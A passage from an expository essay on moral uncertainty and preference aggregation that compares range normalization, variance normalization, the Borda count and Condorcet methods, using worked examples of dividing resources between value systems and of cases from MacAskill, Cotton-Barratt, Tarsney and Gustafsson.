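A's utilities then have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. B's have a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 1/18. B's utilities vary less because the square root rises steeply at first and then flattens, which leaves B fairly well off in most divisions. The factor k on A's utilities is B's standard deviation divided by A's, or √(12/18), which is about 0.816. B's share is 1/(4k²), or 37.5%.

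| Method | Factor k | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-mean | 0.667 | 44% | 56% |
| Median deviation | 0.781 | 59% | 41% |
| Mean difference | 0.8 | 61% | 39% |
| Variance | 0.816 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Range | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Mean-min | 1.333 | 86% | 14% |

The three measures of spread produce nearly the same result here, and all of them give B more than range normalization does. They don't guarantee A a share either. Under variance normalization, A gets nothing unless it has about 38% of the weight, while under range normalization the threshold is a third.

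### Equal distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for variance normalization from the principle of "equal say", which they make precise in two ways. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent theory, a measure that can also lead to range normalization. They suggest imagining that every theory starts out indifferent and gets equal credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

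With two options, we can plot a theory as a point whose coordinates are its ratings of the two options. The indifferent theories, which rate both options equally, form a diagonal line. A theory that rates the options at 4 and 1 is closest to the indifferent theory that rates both at 2.5. It differs from that theory by 1.5 on each option, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. A theory that rates the options at 3 and 4 is only about 0.71 from the line. To give the two theories equal influence, the arbiter has to multiply the second theory's utilities by three. The same construction works with n options in n dimensions.

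The paper states that this distance equals the standard deviation, but it is √n times the standard deviation, which is 1.5 in the first example. The error doesn't matter as long as every theory rates the same n options, because √n is then the same for all theories.

The argument depends on using Euclidean distance. If the distance between two theories is instead the sum of their differences on all the options, giving them equal say requires giving them equal median deviations. If the distance is their largest difference on any single option, equal say requires range normalization, as before.

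These definitions of distance differ in how much weight they let a theory put on a narrow concern. Suppose there are 1,000 options, and one theory values only one of them while another values ten equally. If distance is the sum of the differences, the first theory can value its one option ten times as much as the second values each of its ten. With Euclidean distance, it can value that option about three times as much. If only the largest difference counts, it can value that option no more than the second theory values each of its ten. So the choice of distance already settles much of the dispute between range and variance.

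Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct, but they note in its favor that it is the only distance in this family that treats all directions alike. This makes the geometry well behaved. However, a direction in this space is usually a mixture of ratings for many options, and it is unclear why fairness between theories should require treating such mixtures alike. They also give other arguments for variance.

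### Equal voting power

The second argument for variance normalization borrows the concept of *voting power*, which is the chance that a person's vote decides an election if all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. Theories have different credences instead of one vote each, so the analogous measure is the effect of adding a tiny amount of credence to one theory.

Suppose that before the addition, the combined score of each option is S. Adding a tiny credence p in a theory T changes the score to

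(1 − p)·S + p·T

If T rates two options 1 unit apart, the addition can reverse their order only if S ranks them the other way by less than about p. If T rates them 10 units apart, the addition can reverse a gap of up to about 10p. When p is tiny, the chance that S's gap falls below such a limit is proportional to the limit, so T is ten times as likely to reverse the order in the second case. On average, the chance that T changes the winning option is therefore proportional to T's mean difference, so theories with equal mean differences have equal voting power.

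But winning matters more in some choices than in others. For a utilitarian, deciding whether someone gets pricked with a pin is worth much less than deciding whether a million people die. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to equalize each theory's expected gain from the added credence. In the example, T is ten times as likely to reverse the order when the gap is 10 units rather than 1, and each reversal is worth ten times as much, so its expected gain is a hundred times as large. Expected gain thus depends on the average squared gap between two options. That average is twice the variance, so theories with equal variances have equal expected gains.

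However, the arbiter needs a common unit to compare expected gains, and that unit is what she is trying to find. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore require her to measure the gains on the same normalized scale that she uses to make decisions, and they prove that only variance normalization then gives every theory the same expected gain. This shows that the method is consistent, but not that the gains are equal in any sense independent of it. Someone who thinks that utilities in different systems can't be compared might prefer the mean difference, because that version of the argument compares only probabilities.

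The proof also assumes considerable ignorance. Before the addition, every option must have the same chance of being ahead, and swapping the labels of two options must not change any probabilities. The chance that an option is available must not depend on which others are available. These assumptions may be reasonable for someone who has no idea what choices she will face. They don't fit the division of resources, where almost any system will rate a 50:50 split much like a 51:49 split and quite differently from a 99:1 split. An arbiter also usually knows who the rivals are. If all the others agree strongly about some option, giving extra weight to a system that disagrees will rarely change anything, even if the disagreement adds a lot to that system's variance.

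Since variance is the only method with support from both arguments, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is the best of the statistical methods.

Equal say does not ensure that every party benefits from taking part, though. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but might still cooperate because they reason alike. In one example, the first of two players can do a favor that lowers his own utility by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The second player can't return the favor, and her only available action lowers the first player's utility by 3 and her own by 1. Both players' utilities have the same variance and the same range over the four possible combinations of actions. Maximizing the sum after normalizing by either measure therefore requires the first player to do the favor and get nothing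 in return, so he would do better to refuse the arrangement. The paper instead uses bargaining rules, which select a compromise directly.

### Duplicated options and irrelevant details

Spread depends on how many options there are at each level of utility, so listing an option twice can change it. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories and four options. One theory rates the options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and the other at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. If the decision-maker then splits the last option into two morally equivalent ways of carrying it out, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so normalization shrinks the second theory's utilities by about 5% relative to the first's.

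Their remedy is to give each option a size, called its *measure*, and weight it by that size. If the last option has a quarter of the total measure, its two versions share that quarter, and both variances stay at 54. An arbiter then needs a way to assign sizes to options. When choices are made over time, she also needs to decide which quantity's variance to use, a question earlier work had left open, according to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). That paper trains software agents that act step by step and scales each theory by its average variance over the steps.

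Armstrong raises a related problem that is harder to fix. Suppose one of the arbiter's choices is between two projects that a system rates at 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. She then learns that before choosing, she will find out whether the light from a distant star is redder or bluer than expected, with equal probability. No system cares about the star, but she now has four policies instead of two, because she can make her choice depend on the star's color. The expected utilities of the four policies are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the standard deviation falls to 0.354.

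Variance normalization then stretches this system's utilities by 41% because of a detail that everyone agrees is irrelevant. A system that cares only about a different choice, with no such detail attached, gets no boost. Armstrong calls this "a big worry", since the world is full of irrelevant details, such as the color of the ink in a proposal. Assigning measures to options solves the problem only if the arbiter gives no measure to the policies that depend on the star, so she has to know in advance which details are irrelevant.

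His comparison of five methods comes out as follows.

| Method | Mirror-image views get the same unit | Duplicated options make no difference | Irrelevant details make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |

Median deviation, which he leaves out, gets the same answers as variance. In the example with the star, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

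Armstrong reached a different conclusion from his collaborators. He writes that the project found no method that was clearly superior in every way, and that the "dumbest" one, range normalization, has the best formal properties. But his tests only check whether a method stays stable when someone describes the options differently. Range normalization passes the last two tests because it ignores everything between the best and worst options, which is also why it gives so much influence to views that sort options into just two classes.

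### High stakes and shared units

Like range normalization, variance normalization removes any difference between theories in how much is at stake overall. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this makes it unsuitable as an account of how theories really compare. They imagine a man named Meursault who gradually becomes a nihilist. First he decides that art has no value, then that other people's interests give him no reasons, and finally that even his own happiness is worth nothing. He would naturally think that less is at stake after each step. If he equalized variances, he would have to think that each concern he gave up made the remaining ones more important, until the last step, when everything lost its value at once. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend variance normalization only for theories that have no true comparison.

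Most collections of value systems will include some that share a unit and some that don't. An arbiter could merge those that share a unit before normalizing, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that this can have a perverse result. Suppose three views rate the options X, Y and Z, and the second and third share a unit.

| View | Weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
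| Second | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Merging the second and third views gives averages of 8, 10 and 12. Normalizing stretches these small differences until they are as large as the first view's, and since the merged view has 5/9 of the weight, Z wins. If the arbiter drops the second view, the first has 4/7 of the weight and the third has 3/7, so X wins. X was the second view's favorite option, and it wins only because that view was dropped.

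MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the second and third views separate and scaling both by the same factor, based on the variance of their combined utilities. X then wins in both cases. But if a fanatical view, such as the near-absolutist view about lying, shares a unit with utilitarianism, its enormous utilities dominate the combined variance. Scaling both views down by the same factor then leaves utilitarianism with almost no influence against views outside the pair, even if the near-absolutist view has a credence of only one in a million. The arbiter could prevent this by counting each view's utilities in proportion to its weight, but MacAskill and colleagues don't discuss that step.

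Variance can also fail for a view whose utilities have no limit. It can still handle many such views if extreme utilities are rare enough, which MacAskill and colleagues count as an advantage over range. Suppose a view rates options at 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without end. If each level is five times rarer than the one before, the variance is finite. If each is only three times rarer, the mean is still finite but the variance is infinite, and dividing by an infinite standard deviation would leave the view with no influence. The mean difference and the median deviation remain finite in that case, so they work for some views that variance can't handle. The problem doesn't arise when the options are divisions of a finite stock and every system's utilities over them are limited.

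### Demands that few divisions meet

Spread measures reduce the influence of two-class views that split the options about evenly, but they can greatly increase the influence of a view that almost no option satisfies.

If the earlier all-or-nothing project that competes with System A needs at least 99% of the resources, and all divisions are equally likely, its utility is 1 in 1% of them and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is therefore about 0.1, compared with 0.289 for A. After variance normalization, the project's success adds 10.05 units of utility, while giving up 99% of the resources lowers A's utility by 3.43. The project therefore gets its 99% with 25.5% of the weight, whereas under range normalization it would need almost half.

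The table gives the smallest weight that lets such a project beat A, depending on how much it demands.

| Share the project needs | Range | Variance | Mean difference | Median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 46.4% | 42.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 48.3% | 32.7% | 26.5% |
| 99% | 49.7% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| 99.9% | 50.0% | 9.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A project that needs half the resources is an evenly split two-class view, and every spread measure makes it harder for that project to win than range normalization does. As the project's demands grow, it needs more weight to win under range normalization but eventually needs much less under the spread measures. With variance normalization, a faction with a tenth of the weight could take 99.9% of the resources because nothing less would satisfy it. This is close to fanaticism, although the faction never claimed enormous stakes. It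 gets this power because the arbiter counts all divisions equally, which makes the divisions the faction wants rare.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested that variance would be the most practical measure, because an arbiter can estimate it from a random sample of options instead of searching for the best and worst. Sampling works badly for concentrated demands. If a project needs 99% of the resources, a random sample of 50 divisions has about a 60% chance of including none that gives it enough. The arbiter would then conclude that all divisions were equally good for the project.

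Views that are easily satisfied also benefit from the spread measures. In the earlier case of 20 billion galaxies, A's utility is linear and B's utility from y galaxies is y/(1+y). B is almost fully satisfied in nearly every division, so its utilities hardly vary, and normalizing by spread scales them up greatly. B gets about 141,000 galaxies under range normalization, 29 million under variance, 1.8 billion under mean difference and 2.1 billion under median deviation. Compared with range normalization, A loses more than a tenth of all the galaxies under median deviation, while B's utility rises by less than 0.001%.

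## Using rankings only, as the Borda count does

Range and variance normalization depend on the size of the differences between options, so they don't work for a value system that only ranks its options, as Kant's ethics may do. For such systems, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's *Borda score* in a system is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The arbiter multiplies each score by the system's weight, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

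In one example, a judge named Julia is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. A crowd outside wants him convicted, and if she acquits him, several people will die in a riot. If she orders a retrial, he will be acquitted later, with a much smaller risk of a riot.

| Theory | Credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | −2 | 2 | 0 |
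| A deontological theory | 31% | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | −0.60 | **0.68** | −0.08 |

Julia would convict if she followed the theory she finds most credible, but she gives 65% of her credence to theories that rank convicting last. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

### Why not follow the majority?

A majority vote would also select the retrial, which beats conviction 65 to 35 and acquittal 69 to 31. A Condorcet method is a voting rule that always selects the option that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because giving a theory more credence can make the outcome worse by that theory's own standard.

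In one example, a military commander has four options and divides her credence among five theories. One theory has 1/16 of her credence and ranks the options C, D, B, A. She uses a Condorcet method that picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which is D. New arguments then lead her to raise her credence in this theory to 1/4 and reduce her credence in the others in proportion. The method now picks B, which the theory ranks below D. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that under every Condorcet method, giving a theory more credence can lead to an option that the theory ranks lower. Under the Borda rule, the same change in credence moves the commander from A, which the theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

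Other rules that award points for each position in a ranking also avoid this problem. To single out Borda, MacAskill and colleagues add the condition that all the options tie if, for every pair of options, each is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that Borda is the only rule of this kind that satisfies the condition.

The condition is open to question. Suppose two theories have equal credence and rank three options in opposite orders. The condition requires a three-way tie, but the middle option looks like a sensible compromise. MacAskill and colleagues answer that favoring the middle option is a form of risk aversion, and that someone who is risk-neutral when she adds up utilities should be risk-neutral here too. This answer is less convincing when an arbiter is dividing resources between people, because she may favor the middle option out of fairness.

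### What rankings leave out

The hedonist and the freedom lover rank the uses of the third galaxy in opposite orders, so under the Borda rule bliss, freedom and the mixed society all tie. The three options would still tie if both people rated the mixed society at 0.99, or at 0.01. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer variance normalization to the Borda rule for theories that measure how much better one option is than another.

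Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* shows how much this lost information can matter. Alice has 49% credence in a view that values only pleasure, 49% in a view that also values beauty, and 2% in a theory that only ranks options. The first view favors option A over option B by 1 unit, the second favors B by 100 of the same units, and the ranking theory favors A. With only two options, the Borda rule amounts to a majority vote weighted by credence, so A wins by 51% to 49% even though far more is at stake on the view that favors B.

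A series of such votes can leave every theory worse off. In another of Tarsney's examples, three theories with equal credence face three choices between two options. In each choice, two theories gain 1 from the first option and the third gains 10 from the second. The theory that would gain 10 is different each time. Following the majority gives each theory a total of 2, while choosing the second option every time would have given each of them 10. This result holds without comparing the theories' units, because each theory does worse on its own scale.

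The arbiter can avoid this result by ranking whole plans. The three choices allow eight combinations. If she applies the Borda rule once to all eight, the winner is the combination that gives each theory 10. Each theory ranks it above four of the others, but ranks the majority's combination above only three. A ranking of more options can reflect some of the intensity that a single pairwise choice hides, but the result then also depends on which options are listed.

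### How a worse option can change the winner

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a bystander who sees a runaway train heading toward five people. She can do nothing, flip a switch that sends the train toward one person instead, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. She has credence in three theories:

- 40% in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, then pushing, then doing nothing;
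- 30% in a simple Kantian view, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal;
- 30% in a more sophisticated Kantian view, which ranks doing nothing first, then the switch, then pushing.

Moving the switch beats doing nothing by 0.5 to 0.4. But if the switch can move left or right with the same effect, and these count as two options, doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

As with variance, the remedy is for the arbiter to add up the measures of the options above and below instead of counting them. If each of the original options has a measure of one third, and the two ways of flipping the switch split that option's third between them, flipping the switch wins again, by 0.167 to 0.133.

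This works for exact duplicates but can fail when one version is slightly worse than the other. Suppose System A has 60% of the weight and System B has 40%, and the arbiter can give everything to A, give everything to B, or split the stock. She then adds a second split that wastes a little of the stock, and both systems rank it just below the first. The last column assumes that the two splits share a measure of one third equally.

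| Option | Original three options | With the wasteful split | With the wasteful split, using measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | **0.4** | 0.6 | 0.133 |
| Split | 0 | **1.0** | **0.167** |
| Wasteful split | | −1.0 | −0.167 |
| All to B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.133 |

The first split wins once the options include a worse version of it, the wasteful split, because both systems rank it above that version while their other disagreements partly cancel out. When the arbiter uses measures, the first split's total equals the wasteful split's measure, so the first split wins unless she gives the wasteful one less than 40% of the third they share. The options themselves don't determine whether she should.

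Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to inferior options and minor variants. One remedy he proposes is to weight each option by how often it is ranked first. In this example, only "all to A" and "all to B" would then have any weight, and A would get everything whether or not the wasteful split is an option.

### The standard problem under the Borda rule

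In the standard problem, System A always prefers a larger share for itself, and System B ranks the divisions in the opposite order. If all divisions count equally, giving A a share x has a Borda score of 2x − 1 for A and 1 − 2x for B. With equal weights, the scores cancel and every division ties, but if A has 51% of the weight, it gets everything.

The result would be the same if both value systems were linear, because B's diminishing returns don't affect its ranking. Under the weighted sum rule, those diminishing returns were the reason for sharing the stock. Variance normalization gave B 37.5% of the resources, but under the Borda rule the arbiter has no reason to prefer that division to any other.

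The outcome changes completely if the option set also includes divisions that leave some of the stock unused. Suppose the arbiter counts every possible pair of shares equally, as long as they add up to no more than the whole. The fraction of pairs that give A less than x is 1 − (1−x)². The first few percent of the stock therefore move A past many options, and the last few percent move it past hardly any. B's scores follow the same curve. If A's weight is w, the weighted total is highest when nothing is wasted and

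w·(1 − x) = (1 − w)·x

which gives x = w. Each system's share now equals its weight, so a system with 60% of the weight gets 60% of the stock instead of all of it.

This apparently fair division results from including options that nobody would choose. The division would be the same if B's utility were linear, or if a single galaxy gave B nearly everything it wanted, as long as B still preferred more to less. If the arbiter first removes every division that both systems rank below the same alternative, the heavier system gets everything again.

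### Tarsney's objections and his alternative

Tarsney argues that this sensitivity to irrelevant options makes sense only if Borda scores are a rough substitute for hidden utilities. If we knew that a system had utilities but could see only its ranking, many options between two others might suggest that those two were far apart in value. A system that only ranks options has no such distances to estimate, so he calls turning its ranks into numbers "making things up."

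MacAskill and colleagues present the Borda count as a way to reach a decision when there is no fact about how much better one option is than another. They don't claim that its scores measure such differences. They also accept that removing a losing option can change the winner. The usual objections are that this might let others exploit the decision-maker through a series of trades, or encourage tactical voting. They doubt the first objection and point out that theories can't vote tactically, though the parties to a real division of resources can.

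Tarsney also doubts that anyone can find a principled way to assign measures to options. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (2019), he proposes a Condorcet method called the uncovered set. One option *covers* another if it beats that option head to head and does at least as well against every other option. The arbiter may choose any option that no other option covers. Tarsney thinks this mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods.

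In the example with the wasteful split, "all to A" covers every other option, so adding the wasteful split makes no difference. But with only two value systems, the heavier one wins every head-to-head contest where they disagree. The uncovered set therefore selects the heavier system's favorite option, just as following the most credible theory would. When the weights are equal, the uncovered set excludes only wasteful divisions.

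Another of Tarsney's objections concerns collections in which some theories have utilities and others only rank. For these, MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively suggest treating Borda scores like utilities and equalizing their variance with that of the other theories. Tarsney imagines a million options, of which all ten theories agree that only the same 100 are worth considering. Nine theories rank all the bad options in detail, while the tenth is indifferent among them. The tenth theory's scores then vary so little that equalizing variances multiplies them by about 58 relative to the others. A credence of 1.7% is enough for it to overrule the other nine even if they all agree. (Tarsney puts the figure at 1%, but at that level the nine could still outvote it if they agreed.)

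The all-or-nothing project that needs 99% of the resources benefits in the same way. Under the plain Borda rule, it needs about two thirds of the weight to beat System A. If the arbiter equalizes the variances of the scores, the project needs only about a quarter, as it did under variance normalization.

### Which views gain and which lose

The Borda count favors value systems with weak preferences because it ignores preference strength. Two systems that rank the options the same way give them the same scores, even if how the resources are divided matters little under one and a great deal under the other.

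A value system also gains influence when it ranks many options between its favorite and the option it most wants to avoid. Suppose there are 101 options, and systems with 99% of the weight rank X first and Y second. A system with the remaining 1% ranks Y first and X last. Y beats X, because a gap of 100 places at 1% of the weight outweighs a gap of one place at 99%. Y wins even if the other systems consider it a catastrophe compared with X.

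Under the Borda count, a view with one intense concern does badly if it also has mild preferences about other things. Suppose only one of ten options preserves an old library, and the library's defenders face a rival system that ranks that option last. If the defenders are indifferent among the other nine, they need more than 64% of the weight to win. If they slightly prefer some of the nine to others, and their second choice is the rival's favorite, they need more than 90%. Under range normalization, they would need just over half in either case, provided those slight preferences were weak enough.

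When there are only two options, the Borda rule blocks fanaticism completely. The near-absolutist view, which forbids almost all lying, had a credence of one in a million. Its enormous stakes would have no effect on a choice between lying and not lying. But legitimate differences in stakes have no effect either. If the humans-only view has 51% of the weight and the all-sentient view has 49%, an arbiter who can save either ten humans or 80 animals saves the humans, and she would do the same if there were 80 million animals.

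## Choosing the set of options to normalize over

Range and variance normalization both measure a value system's utilities over a list of options, so someone has to choose the list. Even an outcome that nobody would choose can change the result. In the standard problem, equal ranges give System B 25% of the resources. Suppose the arbiter adds an outcome in which the whole stock goes into a monument that is abhorrent by B's standards. System A assigns the monument a utility of 0, the same as getting nothing, and B assigns it −9. B's range grows from 1 to 10, so normalizing divides its utilities by 10. This is equivalent to setting k to 10, and it reduces B's share to 0.25%.

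B loses 99% of its share because it strongly dislikes a monument that was never going to be built. A's dread of the war reduced A's share in the same way. Even if B disliked the monument less and rated it at −1, its share would fall to 6.25%.

### A grant application nobody would fund

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a philanthropic grant program and has received four applications: cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, eradication of a local disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, and migraine research that involves injecting rats with one randomly selected chemical after another. Abdullah is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do. The last two columns give the totals under range normalization if he has equal credence in the two views, with each view given a weight of 1 instead of 1/2.

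| Application | All-sentient view | Humans-only view | Total without the rat research | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | **1.86** |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | **1.40** | 1.83 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 | | 0 |

Without the rat research, the all-sentient view's ratings run from 10 to 20, so its 5-point preference for eradicating the disease over cash transfers covers half its range. The humans-only view prefers cash by a tenth of its range, so the disease project wins. Adding the rat research widens the all-sentient view's range to 70 points, so the same 5-point preference covers a fourteenth of it and cash wins. Any fourth application that the all-sentient view rated below −30 would have had this effect, provided it did not change the humans-only view's range. Under variance normalization, adding the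 rat research also switches the winner from the disease project to cash.

If we instead treat the two views' ratings as already sharing a unit, the disease project scores 24 and the cash transfers score 20 whether or not anyone proposes the rat research, so the reversal comes entirely from rescaling.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should choose among the first three applications as if he had never received the fourth. The fourth is *dominated*, meaning that some other option is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the economist Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or deleting dominated options can change the result when everyone's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

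### Leaving out dominated options

The obvious remedy is to measure the range or variance over only the undominated options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest this for variance, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* uses a similar normalization to measure how inefficient an outcome is. Abdullah would then ignore the rat research when setting the scale. The arbiter in the standard problem would ignore the monument, because giving everything to B is just as good for A and much better for B.

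But an option counts as undominated if it has even a slight advantage on one view. Suppose A rates the monument at 1.01, just above getting the whole stock. No division of the resources gives A that much, so the monument stays on the list. B's share is again about a quarter of one percent, although the arbiter still wouldn't build the monument.

A stronger condition would rule this out by requiring that the arbiter's choice stay the same when any option she would not have chosen is removed, whether or not that option is dominated. Bargaining theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, though social choice theorists usually use that name for a different condition. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the condition as open to dispute, citing a suggestion from the 1950s by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that the best outcome a party could hope for affects its "levels of aspiration",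 and so may reasonably affect what it gets. This might justify letting A's best outcome influence the scale, but it is harder to see why B should get less because of how bad its worst outcome is.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) examines when options outside the menu may affect how a group ranks the options on it. Some of its axioms concern only redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some gamble over the others. Adding a redundant option doesn't affect range normalization, since a gamble can't be better than its best option or worse than its worst. It can affect variance normalization, because even an exact duplicate can change the variance. The monument isn't redundant, however, because B considers it worse than every gamble on the other outcomes.

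### Normalizing each decision separately

Both problems arise most easily when the arbiter sets a new scale for each decision using only the options then available, as Lockhart's principle requires. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls this *narrow* normalization and contrasts it with *broad* normalization, which uses one scale for every decision she might face.

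When there are only two options, narrow normalization reduces to a weighted majority vote, as the Borda rule does. For each view that isn't indifferent, the preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, or the equivalent under another measure of spread, no matter how much is at stake according to that view.

Majority votes can produce cycles. In this example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, three views rank the options X, Y and Z, with equal differences in utility between neighboring options.

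| View | Weight | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Z | Y | X |
| Second | 30% | X | Z | Y |
| Third | 30% | Y | X | Z |

When only two options are available, the arbiter picks Y over X by 70% to 30%, Z over Y by the same margin, and X over Z by 60% to 40%. If she narrows the three options down by pairs, the winner depends on which pair she starts with. Starting with X and Y leads to Z, starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with Z and X leads to Y.

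On a single scale covering all three options, Z scores 0.55, Y scores 0.50 and X scores 0.45. If she keeps that scale, Z beats Y, Y beats X and Z beats X, so the cycle disappears.

Narrow normalization also makes the result depend on how choices are divided into separate decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also spend a budget on either reducing the risk of human extinction or helping local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

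| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, letting two die and reducing extinction risk is clearly best, since it follows each theory on the question where that theory's stakes are highest. If she normalizes the two choices separately, the theories tie on each, and 51% credence in utilitarianism is enough to break the tie. She would then kill the one person for a gain that is small even by utilitarian standards.

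Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use this case to argue against a bargaining rule, and claim that no direct counterpart of the problem arises when maximizing the weighted sum. That is true if Jenny keeps the scale fixed, but not if she sets a new one for each choice.

### One scale for every decision

Broad normalization avoids the cycle. It also answers Sepielli's objection about small lies, because it allows some decisions to matter more than others under a given view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this an even stronger reason for broad normalization than avoiding the cycle.

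One approach is to take the range or variance of each theory's utilities within each set of options the decision-maker might face, then average these figures, weighting each set by how likely she is to face it. This is preferred to measuring over all conceivable options at once partly because some theories rate an option differently depending on what else is available.

This gives very bad but unlikely options less weight. Suppose the arbiter faces the standard problem, and the monument is on the list 1% of the time. B's average range is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, and its share is 21%. If the monument is on the list 10% of the time, B's average range is 1.9 and its share is about 7%. Measuring ranges once over all conceivable options would give B a share of 0.25%, however unlikely the monument was.

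Even at 1%, the monument still leaves B somewhat worse off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that a broad method no longer depends on which bad options are available today, but it can still depend on whether the wider set of possible options includes a dominated one. An arbiter could combine the two remedies by averaging over only the undominated options in the wider set, which would bring B back to 25% if A does not like the monument.

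Broad normalization is also hard to use. To rate a single option, the arbiter has to know roughly where it falls among all the options she might ever have had. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they are proposing a standard for what makes a choice correct, which need not be a procedure anyone could follow. But an arbiter who has to announce shares needs a procedure, so this is a serious problem for her.

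### Which probabilities to use

A broad method needs a probability for each set of options, and variance normalization also needs a measure over the options themselves. The results depend heavily on both. The table shows what variance normalization gives A in the standard problem under different assumptions about which divisions count. Each row gives its listed divisions equal weight.

| Divisions that count | A's share |
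|---|---|
| A gets anything from 0% to 100% | 62.5% |
| All to A, half each, or all to B | 76% |
| All to A or all to B | 75% |
| A gets 0% to 10% | 5% |
| A gets 40% to 60% | 50% |
| A gets 90% to 100% | 96% |

In the last three rows, the arbiter gets back roughly the division she started with. Within a narrow range of divisions, B's utility is close to a straight line, so comparing the two spreads amounts to comparing what an extra unit of resources is worth to each system there. An arbiter who counts only the divisions she considers realistic has therefore, in effect, already decided the outcome, which is the same circularity that arose when the resource itself was the anchor.

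Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject using the decision-maker's current probabilities for a related reason. Those probabilities change as she learns and acts, so the scale would change too. She might choose an option knowing that she would regret it under the new scale. They propose instead using her *fundamental prior*, the probabilities she starts from before considering any evidence. This prior never changes, but philosophers disagree about whether rationality determines what it should be or it is simply a fact about her psychology.

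Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone ought to do now depends on probabilities she held in the past. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure was introduced only because the theory needs it.

When the value systems belong to different people, they must also decide whose prior to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining people's preferences already requires agreed probabilities. If people disagree about how likely events are, a group's preferences can't both be coherent and respect every unanimous preference. This reply is fair for preferences about risky prospects, but parties dividing a known stock of resources may have no such disagreement, and would then need to agree on a prior solely to set the scale.

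### Choices that turn out worse on every theory

Gustafsson has a more general argument against methods that avoid real comparisons between theories. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a new paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which. She must then choose between a bold option and a compromise, and the bold option will depend on what she has learned.

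| Situation | Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper supports the first theory | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| The paper supports the second theory | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

In each situation there are two options, and the theories disagree about which is better. If she looks only at the available options, the Borda rule, range normalization and variance normalization all select the option that is better according to the theory that now has 60% of her credence. Following the theory she finds most credible gives the same result. She therefore picks the bold option whatever the paper says.

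Before reading the paper, she can calculate her plan's expected value on each theory. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so the plan's expected value on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The figure is the same on the second theory. Always choosing the compromise would give 4 on both, so she can be certain that her plan is worse whichever theory is true, without comparing the theories' units. This result holds whenever the paper shifts her credence by less than 25 percentage points.

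Gustafsson also gives a version in which a separate coin toss determines the options, since it may seem odd for them to depend on the paper's content. The bold option is now worth 7 on the theory the coin favors and 1 on the other, while the compromise is worth 6 on both. With the same shift to 60%, the methods yield an expected 5.3 on each theory, while always compromising yields 6.

Someone could avoid this by normalizing over the complete plans available at the start. In the first example, she would then choose the compromise in both situations. But her choice after reading the paper would depend partly on options she could no longer reach. Gustafsson finds that implausible, and sees no reason why the starting point should keep its special status later.

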